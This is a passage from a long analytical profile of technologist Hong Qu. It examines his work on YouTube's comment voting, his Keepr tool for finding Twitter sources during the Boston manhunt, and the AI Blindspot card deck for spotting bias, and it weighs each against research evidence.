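# Hong Qu: from designing YouTube to working on AI bias and accountability

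## Hong Qu's career and what he learned designing YouTube's comments

Hong Qu is an American technologist who designed parts of YouTube in its first years and has since worked in journalism, university teaching and philanthropy. In 2019 he and three colleagues created AI Blindspot, a deck of cards that prompts developers to look for ways their AI system might cause unintended harm. Much of his public work since then concerns AI bias and accountability, an interest he traces partly to an assignment to make YouTube's comments less nasty.

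AI bias means systematic errors or unequal treatment by an AI system that disadvantage some groups of people. For example, a loan-screening model is biased if it rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. AI is accountable when its makers and users must explain its decisions, answer for harm and offer a way to challenge the result. In *Hong Qu* (2020), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Qu explained accountability using the example of a webcam. If the webcam breaks, the buyer can complain or use the warranty, but someone whom an AI tool rejects for a loan usually has no such recourse.

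| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Graduates from Wesleyan University; later takes a master's degree at UC Berkeley's School of Information |
| 2005 or 2006 | Joins YouTube, which Google buys in late 2006 |
| 2009 or 2010 | Leaves Google and moves into journalism, studying at Columbia's journalism school |
| 2013 | Visiting fellow at Harvard's Nieman Foundation, working on Keepr, a tool that helps reporters find sources on Twitter |
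| 2010s | Vice-president of product at Upworthy and chief technology officer at Fusion, both media companies |
| 2019 | Co-creates AI Blindspot in a program run by Harvard and MIT |
| 2020 | Fellow at Stanford; starts a PhD in network science at Northeastern University |
| After April 2024 | Chief technology officer of the Doris Duke Foundation |

The last date is inferred from the Doris Duke Foundation (2024) giving the post to someone else that April. Sources also disagree about when he joined and left YouTube. The Lenfest Institute's *Hong Qu*, a biography from a journalism organisation whose board he once sat on, gives 2006 as the year he joined, but he remembers the company having ten employees, which fits 2005 at least as well. He told Stanford HAI that he left the tech industry in 2010, but told Rubenstein, in *What Artificial Intelligence Can’t See*, an interview for Wesleyan's magazine,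 that he left Google in 2009. He may have left Google some months before he left the industry, but neither interview confirms this.

Sources also differ on his job title. Harvard University's *Hong Qu* describes him as one of the first engineers, Winthrop House's *Hong Qu* calls him a "founding engineer", and in his own recollection for Stanford HAI he was a product designer. He probably did both jobs, as people in tiny companies often do. ONA's *Hong Qu*, a speaker biography from the Online News Association, says he designed, coded and launched features, and he told Rubenstein that he wrote code to recommend videos and channels.

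### What he designed at YouTube

Qu's biographies credit him with the homepage, user channels and video sharing. The Winthrop House biography also lists skippable ads, but the Harvard and Lenfest biographies don't. Qu also mentions the interface for finding related videos, but YouTube (2005) already described a related-videos list on its blog in August 2005, so he may well have redesigned a feature that someone else had started.

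In his slides on YouTube's design process, Qu described releasing changes weekly and combining usage data with usability studies, in which researchers watch people try to use a page. YouTube's blog from those years fits this description. In October 2006, the company launched QuickLists, a way to save videos for later, after staff noticed users opening many browser windows to line videos up. YouTube (2009) described an experiment in which users arranged the features of a video page themselves, and people who came only to watch wanted very few of them. A team working this way quickly learns whether people can use a feature and whether they do, but learns much less about how people treat one another once they have it.

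The patents show the team's interest in getting viewers to talk to each other. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Hong Qu* includes patents by several people of that name, but six belong to Google and list YouTube colleagues as co-inventors. These six come from two applications, both dated 6 December 2007. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Real-time video commenting*, described a system that switches on a viewer's camera when they want to comment, records the comment and attaches it to the original video, where later viewers see a thumbnail of it. Qu, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative streaming of video content*, described virtual rooms in which people add videos to a shared stream, watch them together and chat in real time. The patents prove only that the inventors worked out these ideas, so we don't know whether either system would have made conversation kinder.

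### The comments redesign

By Qu's account to Stanford HAI in 2020, YouTube's founders asked him if he could fix the comments, which were negative and snarky. He worked on the problem with an engineer and a product manager. They found the technical work easier than setting a tone. They eventually copied Digg, a site where users voted news stories and comments up or down. The team was optimistic about people, he recalled, and expected users to vote up the most constructive or meaningful comments. Instead, users voted up the most obnoxious ones and voted down anyone they disagreed with. He argued that an algorithm that keeps promoting the comments that win such votes eventually produces a community with the same tone.

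This can happen even if most users aren't unpleasant. Suppose a beginner posts a violin performance. One comment explains how to fix the bowing, and another jokes that it sounds like a cat in a washing machine. The same number of people see both, but the joke takes two seconds to read, and many more of them vote on it.

| Invented comment | Up | Down | Up minus down | Share of votes that are up |
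|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowing advice | 12 | 1 | +11 | 92% |
| Cat joke | 60 | 25 | +35 | 71% |

A site that ranks comments by up votes minus down votes puts the joke first, although voters disliked it far more often than the advice. The advice is now lower on the page. If it gets only a third as many readers in the next hour, and people vote as before, the scores become roughly +70 for the joke and +15 for the advice, and a newcomer could fairly conclude that mockery is normal there. Ranking by the share of up votes would have put the advice first. So the outcome depends on the scoring rule as well as on the users, which Qu's account doesn't mention.

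He was also recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and his account only partly matches YouTube's own blog. The blog does confirm that hateful comments were a problem. In October 2006, the month Google agreed to buy the company, YouTube (2006) published a plea headed "Please Be Decent and Kind", in which two employees, Maryrose and Mia, wrote that they had seen hateful comments about users' sexual orientation, weight, looks and skin colour. (Maryrose is very likely Maryrose Dunton, a co-inventor on the shared-viewing patents.) On the same day, the moderation team announced new community guidelines for videos and text and said it was developing tools to help users defend themselves against harassment.

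Ten months later, on 24 August 2007, YouTube (2007) announced thumbs up and down votes on comments, which it called a new comment moderation system. It also announced a menu that let viewers choose which comments to display by rating. By then YouTube had long had more than ten employees. Either the founders made their request well before the feature appeared, or Qu is remembering two periods as one.

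Users objected almost at once, and two weeks after the launch YouTube returned the full comments page to chronological order and promised video owners a switch to turn voting off (YouTube, *Update on New Comments System*, 2007). It added the switch that December (YouTube, *Site Update 12/12*, 2007). YouTube introduced a "highlights view" that showed top-rated comments first only in March 2010, around or after the time Qu left (YouTube, *New video page adds comments highlight view and ratings improvements*, 2010). So for most of his years there, votes seem to have worked mainly as an optional filter. His warning about an algorithm that keeps promoting snark applies better to the later design than to the one he helped build.

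### Did voters reward the worst comments?

For *How Useful are Your Comments?* (2010), Siersdorfer, Chelaru and colleagues collected about 6.1 million comments on 67,290 YouTube videos in 2009, while the thumbs were in use. They compared 100,000 comments rated +5 or higher with 100,000 rated −5 or lower to find the words that best distinguished the two groups. Words like "love", "perfect" and "beautiful" marked the popular comments, while swear words, slurs and insults marked the unpopular ones. A separate test on about 5,000 comments, using a dictionary that scores words for sentiment, gave similar results. They concluded that the community generally did not promote offensive comments.

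This is fairly direct evidence against Qu's version, at least as a statement about YouTube as a whole, but it isn't conclusive. A word list that catches slurs still misses sarcasm, and the cat joke above contains no rude words. Much of the popular vocabulary looks like fans praising singers, and music videos had the highest comment ratings of any category. Politics videos had significantly more negatively rated comments than other categories, as you would expect if people there were voting down their opponents. A designer who spent his days reading the worst threads could have seen what Qu describes and still have been wrong about the average comment.

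Research on other sites gives Qu more support. The Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*, a study of the New York Times comment section, found that comments with partisan or uncivil terms tended to get more recommendations from readers. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) suggests how this finding could fit with the YouTube data. It used Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, to score posts on X. Likes and other rewards rose with toxicity up to about 0.14 and then fell, and the most rewarded one per cent of posts were less toxic than the typical post. Since rewards peaked at mild toxicity, "snarky" may have been a better word for what Qu saw than "most obnoxious".

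Recent data from YouTube also gives some support to his other observation, that people vote down whoever they disagree with. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) compares likes on uncivil comments by whom they attack. On conservative channels, attacks on Kamala Harris got 2.69 times as many likes as uncivil comments with no clear target, while attacks on Donald Trump's supporters got 0.39 times as many. The pattern was much weaker on liberal channels, where attacks on Trump did not get significantly more likes than comments with no clear target. The result suggests that many likes are votes for a side, but it doesn't show whether rude comments get more likes than polite ones, because every comment in the comparison was uncivil.

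Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, found little sign in 42 million comments on four news sites that voting taught people to write better. They paired commenters who had similar histories and had written comments of similar quality, but whose comments were received differently, one well and the other badly. Commenters who were badly received wrote worse afterwards, posted about 30 per cent more often and voted down others more. Those who were well received didn't improve. People who got no reaction posted less often, so ignoring a bad comment may work better than punishing it. The pairing is a substitute for a true experiment, and the software that judged quality agreed only loosely with human readers, but the pattern held on all four sites.

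Scores are also noisy. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) artificially raised or lowered the scores of randomly chosen items on a social news site by a small amount. Lowering a comment's score in this way reduced its final score by 37 per cent on average, whatever the comment was like.

### Can technology fix a social problem?

The experience taught Qu that "you can't solve a problem by throwing more tech at it," he told Stanford HAI. He said designers need social science, philosophy and an understanding of power, and have to stop negativity at the level of community guidelines, values or norms. He gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the industry. He told Rubenstein he had also learned at Berkeley that any code carries its writer's assumptions and values. The YouTube team, for example, built the comment voting system on the assumption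 that people would reward quality, but users behaved differently.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on roughly the mechanism that disappointed him. In *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, Berry and Taylor (2017) tested it on large public Facebook pages in the summer of 2016. For 45.4 million pairings of a viewer and a post, Facebook randomly showed comments either newest first or ranked by users' reactions. A model trained on human ratings scored each comment for whether it added to the conversation. Ranking by reactions raised the average score of comments at the top of the page from 0.2 to 0.45. Comments that viewers then wrote were 50 per cent more likely to be of high quality, and the gain appeared among both habitually good and habitually poor commenters.

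This result may not apply directly to YouTube in 2007. Facebook shows people's photos beside their comments, and part of the gain came from pushing down comments that only tagged a friend. Judging whether a comment "adds to the conversation" is also different from judging whether it is kind. Taylor also worked for Facebook. Still, random assignment at that scale is much stronger evidence than one designer's memory, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking by votes must make a discussion worse.

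Ranking comments without votes can also help. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) used software to rank comments in two ways, one favouring reasoned points and the other favouring real questions, and showed mock-ups to 460 American news readers. Under a political opinion piece, both orderings made the comments seem less hostile and more trustworthy than the newspaper's own order did. Under a restaurant article, they changed very little. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta work at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds such software, and their study measured readers' impressions of ten comments, not their behaviour.

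Longer trials on real platforms have found small effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used five alternative rankings to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports that design changes made posts on an experimental network less toxic but made no significant difference to comments.

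Qu seems right that technology alone won't make a community civil, but the stronger version of his claim, that the remedy has to come from norms instead, looks shakier. YouTube tried norms first. It published its plea and its guidelines in October 2006, and ten months later it still thought the comments needed a new system. The two remedies are also hard to separate. Berry and Taylor think their ranking worked because it showed newcomers what a normal comment looked like, so ranking is one way a site sets its norms. Shmargad, Coe and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and the Dynamics of Online Incivility*, found the same link in more than 6,000 newspaper comments. People who were repeatedly uncivil got more up votes when the comments nearby were also uncivil, and fewer when they weren't. On that evidence, votes amplify a page's existing tone, and Qu's team added voting to pages where the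 tone was already bad.

YouTube went on to combine the two approaches. Tubefilter's *YouTube Updates Comments, Announces Beta Test For Comment-Filtering Algorithm* (2016) reported that YouTube was letting creators pin a comment to the top of the page and mark others with a heart, and that it planned to test automatic filtering. Pins and hearts are software, but they let creators set the tone. In 2020, Qu thought YouTube's comments were still notoriously negative. He hadn't given up on software, though. Within a few years of leaving Google, he was writing Keepr, a program to pick out credible tweets for reporters.

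## Keepr and the case for software that assists reporters

In 2010 Qu moved to New York and enrolled at Columbia's journalism school. He recalled in the 75th anniversary issue of Nieman Reports, a Harvard magazine about journalism, that his friends asked why he would quit Google for a dying industry. He also taught at the City University of New York (CUNY) and joined the founding team of Upworthy, a news aggregation site that had 20 million visitors a month by September 2013. Earlier that year he left Upworthy for Harvard's Nieman Foundation, which brings journalists to the university to study. The foundation had started visiting fellowships in 2012 for people with a project that might improve journalism, including programmers and designers, according to its *Nieman Announces 2013 Visiting Fellows*.

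Qu's project was Keepr. He spoke about it at MIT Comparative Media Studies on 19 September 2013, and the department published a summary of the talk. He traced the idea to 2009, when Twitter users broke the news that a plane had come down in the Hudson River, and to a venture capitalist who told him there was gold in the "exhaust fumes" of social media. At Nieman he heard Paula Molina, a Chilean radio journalist, describe improvising on air after the 2010 earthquake with hardly any information from the field. He said her story validated his goal.

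### How Keepr worked

Qu had told Nieman he would summarise live-tweeted events by finding the tweets with the "strongest resonance". He found that resonance was fairly easy to compute but the wrong target. The tweets that people quote and link to most carry the mainstream version of a story, which can be late or wrong. On 17 April 2013, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, CNN wrongly reported an arrest, and people retweeted the report 3,809 times. A ranking by resonance would have pushed that tweet towards the top.

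The program he built instead worked on one search at a time:

1. A reporter types a search term. Keepr asks Twitter's API, the interface through which other programs request its data, for the 100 most recent matching tweets.
2. Keepr splits the tweets into words and short phrases.
3. It counts them and suggests the most frequent ones as related topics.
4. It counts which accounts the tweets mention and lists the most-mentioned ones as possible sources.
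5. The reporter clicks on a topic or an account, and Keepr repeats the process with a new search.

Keepr also extracted links, photos and videos. It put news reports in a column on the left, amplifiers in the middle and possible sources on the right. Amplifiers were accounts with many followers that spread a story, whether or not their owners had witnessed it.

Qu's colleagues at Nieman told him that suggesting topics "isn't enough" and pushed him towards listing sources. A reporter who learns that many people are tweeting about Watertown still needs someone to call, ideally a person who is there or an expert on the place.

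A weakness of plain counting is that some words are always common. In a search for "suspects", "police" will probably rank high whatever is happening, whereas a sudden jump in "Watertown" is news. Qu knew this, and in *Keepr* (2013), his slides for the MIT talk, he linked to work by the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg on detecting such bursts. But the slides call Keepr's method "Topic Extraction by Term Frequency", and they don't show whether it compared a word's count with its usual level.

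The sample was also tiny. Seth Mnookin, who taught science writing at MIT and introduced the talk, pointed out that 100 tweets is nothing in a big event. Qu answered that Twitter's API allowed 100 and that a much larger sample would take too long to be real-time. NPR reported in 2023 that there were 27.8 million tweets about the bombing that week. That is about 46 a second on average, so 100 tweets would cover roughly two seconds. A search for one word would reach further back, since only some of the tweets contain it, but each sample would still cover only a short period.

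### The Watertown manhunt

Keepr's one documented field test came during the search for the marathon bombers. On Thursday night, 18 April, a gunman killed a police officer at MIT, and the manhunt moved to Watertown. Qu described the night in an essay for Nieman Reports. He was at home in Harvard Square when five police cars sped past his window. He opened TweetDeck, a program that shows live Twitter searches in columns, but the column for "suspects" moved too fast to read, so he searched for the same word in Keepr. It returned the terms "MITShooting", "Police Radio" and "Watertown". "Police Radio" came up because thousands of people were listening to a live stream of it.

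Keepr also showed that many tweets mentioned a user called Michael Skolnik. Skolnik seems to have been compiling other people's reports rather than watching events himself. Qu later said that much of Skolnik's information may have come from Mnookin, who had driven to the scene after a campus alert. Qu read through Skolnik's tweets by hand to see whom he retweeted and mentioned, then did the same with those people. From this he built a Twitter list of about 15 users who were on the scene and tweeting what they saw.

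This was a good result, and Keepr helped him start quickly, but it's harder to say how much he needed it. Nothing suggests that the journalist Danny Sullivan had Keepr when he compiled a list that Qu called more comprehensive. Tens of thousands of people used Sullivan's list that night.

Qu's program also returned a false report. At one point, he wrote, everyone was tweeting that police had both suspects in custody, and a Keepr search for "Watertown" filled up with these tweets. But the second suspect was still free until police caught him the following evening. Qu closed his shades, turned off the lights and kept checking Twitter. He couldn't sleep, partly because he didn't know who or what to believe.

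### Four signs of a credible source

That night Qu asked himself why he trusted some accounts more than others, and he came up with four signs of source credibility. He applied them by hand. His September slides list "source verification" as part of the algorithm, using location and social media profiles, but they don't show whether he had built it. Even a finished version of the functions on those slides would have covered only part of what he was checking:

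| Sign | What Qu looked for | What the listed functions could add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | She says where she is, or her tweets carry coordinates | Read any coordinates |
| Confirmation by several sources | Other eyewitnesses see, mention or retweet her | Count mentions, without knowing who was really there |
| Original footage | She posts her own photos or video, or quotes officials | Extract images, without knowing who took them |
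| Accuracy over time | Her profile, older tweets and reports that night hold up | Find her other profiles |

The signs are sensible, but they favour people who already have a reputation. Betsy O'Donovan, a community journalist who was also a Nieman fellow, noticed this in Nieman Reports' *The Signal and the Noise*. By her count, 18 of the 20 people on Qu's list were trained journalists or journalism students (Qu had said about 15, so the list had probably grown). She suspected journalists' larger followings had pushed them up Keepr's rankings. She also thought their tweets were better, because training had taught them to check facts and leave themselves out of the story.

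Both explanations are plausible, and the list doesn't show which matters more. At least one amateur, Andrew Kitzenberg, had a better view than most reporters. He photographed the shootout from his home in Watertown and posted the pictures on Twitter. The editor of the local paper saw them, contacted him and quickly published them, as Nieman Reports recounted after a panel discussion that May. The paper already followed many Watertown residents on Twitter, so it could find local witnesses regardless of how often other people mentioned them.

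### Augmentation

Qu presented Keepr as a way to divide work between reporters and software. In *Keepr presentation at DataGotham 2013*, his slides for a data conference a week before the MIT talk, he described reporters as overworked and underpaid. He argued that computers count very fast, but humans are far better at making value judgments and telling stories. He told the MIT audience that reporters covering Obamacare would keep two TweetDeck columns open and scan them by eye for leads. If software did the scanning, they could spend that time investigating sources and adding context.

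T.L. Taylor, an ethnographer, asked Qu how he dealt with the enthusiasm for big data and algorithms. "It is Intelligence Augmentation, or IA, not Artificial Intelligence, or AI," he replied. He said the algorithm detected patterns but didn't derive values or meanings. As an example of what software couldn't do, he cited that year's leak of American surveillance files. Edward Snowden took the files to journalists at the Guardian, who met him and made a judgment call before publishing.

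Watertown fits this description well, since Qu did most of the important work by hand. But counting and judging are harder to separate than he made it sound. Counting mentions already means deciding who deserves a reporter's attention, and a reporter in a hurry will start at the top of the list. Mentions also tend to go to people who are already popular, much as votes did on YouTube's comments. Ian Condry, another member of the MIT audience, warned that the values built into platforms and algorithms could become a form of manipulation.

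The argument also gets weaker as software improves, if it depends on what software can't do. Keepr could only count, but a language model can now read a thread and pick out who claims to have been at the scene. Qu had given another reason for human judgment that April, in *Social media and the Boston bombings* (2013), an essay he published the day before the manhunt began. He argued that the public needs news organisations with enough credibility to vouch for the eyewitness, the amplifiers and the information itself. That reason holds even with better software, because a newsroom that vouches for a false report loses its readers' trust.

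### Objections at MIT

The most basic objection to Keepr is that a claim can be repeated often without being true. Qu raised it himself, with a slide full of tweets announcing "two suspects in custody". Suppose 60 of 100 tweets say this. If 60 people each saw the arrests, the report is almost certainly true. If one person misheard the police radio and 59 others repeated it, the only evidence is that person's mistake. Keepr counts 60 tweets in both cases. This was a large problem after the Boston bombing. NPR cited a 2013 study that classed 29 per cent of the most viral content as false information or rumour, and another 50 per cent as opinion or feeling.

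Qu replied that checking sources is the reporter's job, and that getting a story right matters more than getting it first. He also wanted to map who said a word such as "boat", who else said it and to whom. (Police found the second suspect hiding in a boat.) The map could show whether 60 tweets came from many witnesses or one, but in September 2013 it was still on his list of things to build.

In a live demonstration, Qu searched for "Obamacare", and Keepr listed John Boehner, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, as a source. Erik Stayton objected that Boehner looked more like a sink, because people were sending messages to him. Qu conceded that the algorithm just counted how often a user appeared. He said it worked better for breaking news, when the users it found were usually real sources posting images and links, and he hoped journalists would be able to tell the difference. His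 answer is only partly convincing, because Watertown was breaking news and Keepr still led him first to Skolnik, who was useful mainly because of the people he was quoting.

Jim Paradis asked about people who aren't on social media. Qu said this had probably been his biggest concern while developing Keepr, since Twitter's users came from a particular demographic. He said a good journalist would not expect the full story from Keepr and would still have to visit neighbourhoods and make phone calls. That is fair, but reporters need time to do this. Denise Cheng, who had worked in local journalism, thought Keepr might free reporters to go out and talk to people, but an editor could just as easily ask them for more stories instead.

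His weakest answers were about the platforms. When Mnookin asked whether people might tire of producing content for billion-dollar companies, Qu said that companies come and go while the behaviour persists. He added that companies were respecting people's privacy and that only the government was not. Sasha Costanza-Chock objected that social media firms take free work from their users, mine their data and sell it. Qu replied that if a platform became too bad, another would take its place, and that fairer payment for users and better media literacy would help. Costanza-Chock asked whether everyone would leave Facebook if it became too invasive, and the notes contain no direct answer. People stay on a platform because their friends and readers are there, so leaving is a poor remedy for any one person. Qu depended on a platform himself, as Keepr drew mainly on Twitter's data and could fetch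 only as much as Twitter allowed.

### Money, users and what became of it

On 22 January 2014 the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, named Keepr one of 24 winners of its $35,000 prototype grants (Everts, 2014, *Knight Announces 24 Prototype Fund Winners Focused on Human-Centered Design*). The fund existed to turn ideas into demonstrations, so the grant is evidence that Keepr looked promising, but not that reporters were using it.

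There is little evidence that journalists were using Keepr. Qu's slides list alerts among the things journalists want, and he built an email alert feature, but he told the MIT audience that nobody had signed up for it. He guessed that people didn't want to give their email address to an unknown site. He was still promoting the alerts early in 2014, in *How Keepr helps journalists search social for meaning*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. He had also announced a trial for newsrooms, and the advertisement for his MIT talk promised reports of how newsrooms were using the tool, but neither the notes of the talk nor the article names a newsroom that used it.

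Qu told Journalism.co.uk, "In itself, Keepr is agnostic to getting it right." Others credited it with more than it could do. Nieman Reports described it as an application for "separating good sources from bad", and Dalton (2015) wrote in *Advancing Journalism Innovation, One Fellowship at a Time* that Qu had "sorted fact from fiction".

On 11 March 2014, seven weeks after the grant, the television and digital network Fusion announced Qu as its chief technology officer, according to Ramos-Weiner (2014), in *Fusion designates Hong Qu Joins Chief Technology Officer*. The new job may well have left him little time for Keepr, though he doesn't seem to have said so publicly. He had made the program open source, and its code is still on GitHub, a site for sharing software. His Harvard web page also still lists the program and links to a demonstration, but it isn't clear when he last worked on Keepr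 or whether anyone uses it now.

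## Harvard and AI Blindspot: asking developers to look for bias

With Keepr, Qu had relied on reporters to catch the software's mistakes. By 2019 he was at Harvard, working on how developers could catch their own mistakes while still building a system. He held several posts there, some at the same time.

| Post | Dates found |
|---|---|
| Participant in the Assembly program | March to June 2019 |
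| Program director for technology, Shorenstein Center | In post in October 2019 |
| Research director, Harvard Kennedy School | At some point between 2019 and 2021 |
| Adjunct lecturer in public policy, Harvard Kennedy School | By the 2020–21 academic year, and still in October 2026 |
| Research fellow, Malcolm Wiener Center for Social Policy | Undated |

The Shorenstein and Wiener centres are both part of the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. The source for his Shorenstein title is *AI Blindspot* (2019), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice for a talk he gave that October. Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, where he was a non-resident fellow, called him a research director, which may be another name for the same job. His Kennedy School profile lists the lectureship and the Wiener Center fellowship.

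It isn't clear whether Qu still teaches. The Lenfest Institute says he taught before he moved to the Doris Duke Foundation. But *Doris Duke Foundation Hires Chief Technology Officer*, a 1 October 2026 report in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, still describes him as an adjunct lecturer. The report also suggests that he joined the foundation in about September 2026.

Qu teaches data visualisation. In the introductory course, students turn data into charts and dashboards. Qu had them work on this twice a week, with an optional Friday workshop (*Data and Information Visualization*, 2023). The advanced course adds design thinking and data ethics. According to Harvard Kennedy School, students in the advanced course now learn Python by prompting AI assistants to write and debug code. Qu also wrote a teaching case with Annie White and Nil Tuzcu, *A User-Centered Design Process for Data-Driven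 Policymaking* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023). It uses Metroverse, a project of Harvard's Growth Lab, to teach students how to design data displays for policymakers.

### The Assembly program and the nine cards

Assembly was a three-month program run by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and the MIT Media Lab. The 2019 round brought together 17 people to work on the ethics and governance of AI, including a DeepMind researcher and a technology adviser to the governor of Washington state, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019). They formed four teams. Qu's teammates were Dan Taber, Jeff Wen and Ania Calderon, who ran the Open Data Charter and had earlier led open-data work for the Mexican government. The team complained that audit tools often checked only one part of an AI system.

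Calderon, Taber and colleagues (2019), in *AI Blindspot*, defined blindspots as "oversights in a team's workflow that can generate harmful unintended consequences". They traced these oversights to unconscious bias and to inequalities built into society. They wrote that everyone has blindspots, but that teams can reduce the harm by deliberately looking for them. This first version of the deck has nine cards, and Calderon and colleagues later added two more.

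| Stage | Card | What to check | Example on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Purpose | Whether the tool suits the problem | Phone records didn't help track Ebola in Sierra Leone, because the virus spreads by direct contact |
| Planning | Representative Data | Whether the data reflect the people affected | A program found 95% of melanomas, against 89% for doctors, but worked only on light skin |
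| Planning | Abusability | How someone could misuse the system | Foreigners bought Facebook ads to influence elections |
| Planning | Privacy | How to protect personal information | Misuse of welfare claimants' data can cost them housing or jobs |
| Building | Discrimination by Proxy | Whether other data stand in for gender, race and so on | Amazon's hiring tool was biased against women |
| Building | Explainability | Whether people can understand a decision | A lender may be unable to justify a complex model's credit score |
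| Building | Optimization Criteria | Whether the measure of success could cause harm | A hospital built a cancer screening system to maximise accuracy alone |
| Deploying | Generalization Error | Whether real conditions differ from the training data | Facebook's filter missed shootings filmed on head-mounted cameras |
| Deploying | Right to Contest | Whether people can challenge a decision | A murder defendant challenged DNA-matching software, and the judge excluded the sample |

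Each card has a summary of the blindspot, a real example, lists of actions to consider and people to consult, and a QR code that links to further reading. There is also a blank "joker" card for blindspots the team hadn't thought of.

Some of the examples are very compressed. On the Optimization Criteria card, for instance, it isn't obvious what is wrong with accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A program that labels every patient healthy is right 990 times, so it is 99 per cent accurate, but it finds no cancers. The card recommends monitoring several measures, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cancers found and would be zero for this program.

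Another Assembly team, Kaleidoscope, was more pessimistic about bias. It argued that any system for classifying people reflects its makers' place in society, so nobody can build an unbiased one that suits everyone. Qu's team didn't promise to remove bias either, and wrote that there was "no silver bullet". But a team that accepts Kaleidoscope's argument has to decide whose view to build in, and it can't do that just by looking for oversights.

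### How a model can disadvantage women without knowing who they are

The Discrimination by Proxy card describes how easily a company can make the mistake of deleting gender from its data and assuming that its model can no longer discriminate. According to the card, Amazon's internal hiring algorithm didn't use gender as a predictive feature, but it learned from past hiring to mark down applicants whose CVs referred to gender, for example by mentioning a "women's" team.

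Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 old job applications from equally qualified people. Its managers had hired 20 per cent of the men but only 10 per cent of the women.

| Invented group | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who mention a women's team | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Other women | 140 | 14 | 10% |
| Men | 800 | 160 | 20% |

Without gender in the data, the model can't tell the last two groups apart. Of the 940 CVs that don't mention a women's team, 174, or 18.5 per cent, led to a job. Of the 60 that do mention one, 10 per cent led to a job. If the model scores new applicants by these rates, the captain of a women's football team gets 10 and an equally good man gets 18.5.

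The average woman in this example scores about 16, so the model is less biased than the managers were, but only because it has a single clue to go on. Real CVs also contain hobbies, schools and career breaks. With more of these clues, the model can better tell women from men, and its scores get closer to the managers' original 10 and 20.

The card recommends four actions:

- consider how past practice in the field might have biased the data
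- consult experts and do research with the people affected
- find and remove features that correlate with vulnerable groups
- develop a numerical test of fairness across groups

The card also suggests consulting social scientists, human rights advocates and statisticians. Oddly, it omits "affected communities", which six of the nine cards include.

Removing features works perfectly in the invented example, where everyone scores 18 once the mention of women's teams is deleted. It works less well when hundreds of details each reveal a little about gender, especially if some of them, such as years of experience, also matter for the job. Testing is more dependable, but it requires the company to know which applicants are women. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report that restrictions on collecting demographic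 data often hinder this kind of work.

The company also has to choose a test. It could compare the share of all men the model selects with the share of all women, or compare only qualified men and women. The two tests can disagree if one group of applicants is better qualified. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often don't understand such differences. Some ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and picked ones that made their model look fair. The card gives developers a reason to test for bias, but they would need a statistician to tell them how to do it.

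### YouTube's recommendations at MozFest

Later in 2019 the team ran a workshop at MozFest, a festival organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. AI Blindspot (2019) said the aim was to "ground-truth" the nine cards, meaning to find out where they helped and where they had gaps. According to the slides, AI Blindspot's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities* (2019), the team planned two 20-minute simulations, one about automated recruitment and the other about face recognition at border crossings. Participants played executives, developers, members of affected communities or civil society activists, and answered each question from that point of view.

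A worked case on YouTube's recommendation algorithm came before the simulations. Qu had written code to recommend videos at YouTube. The slides list the signals the algorithm used, including viewing history, search history, location and age, and then apply several cards to it. For the Optimization Criteria card, they quote an argument that ranking videos by clicks promotes clickbait and that watch time measures engagement better.

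Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each. A hundred people click on the first and leave after 20 seconds, while 40 click on the second and stay for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the second gets more watch time, 200 minutes to 33. Watch time seems the better measure here, but it would also rank a conspiracy video that holds 40 people for ten minutes above both. YouTube's comment votes had the same weakness, because they recorded reactions and the team had hoped to measure quality.

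Purpose is the first card in the deck but comes last in the slides, where the question of what YouTube's recommendation algorithm is for appears under three question marks. This was probably the right order for a system that already existed, because it is hard to judge whether watch time is a good measure until someone has decided what it should measure.

The case also exposes a weakness in the idea of a blindspot. YouTube deliberately chose watch time over clicks, and a company that earns money from advertising has an obvious reason to want people to keep watching. Cards can help a team notice a harm it has missed, but they are much less useful if the company knows about the harm and accepts it.

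### The case for asking simple questions

There is a good argument for using a card deck to look for bias in AI. The systems described on the cards failed at very different points. The melanoma program's problem began with data collection, and Facebook's filter failed on footage unlike anything in its training data. A team that tests only the finished model's accuracy on its own data could miss both problems. Neither failure required anyone to mean harm, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing AI Blindspot* (2019) warns that unforeseen problems can do great damage "even with the best of intentions".

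Research supports this diagnosis. Many developers in studies published between 2019 and 2022 hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work, according to Deng and colleagues, and some found bias in their systems only by chance. Statistical software is little help to developers who don't know they have a problem. A card takes a few minutes to read, and the team released the deck under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Four of the nine cards also fill a gap by covering planning, since most tools for responsible AI concentrate on a model's outputs.

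There is some evidence that written prompts can work, too. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which practitioners said Google's People + AI Guidebook, a set of design guidelines, had alerted them to risks to customers they had overlooked.

### Do toolkits change what companies do?

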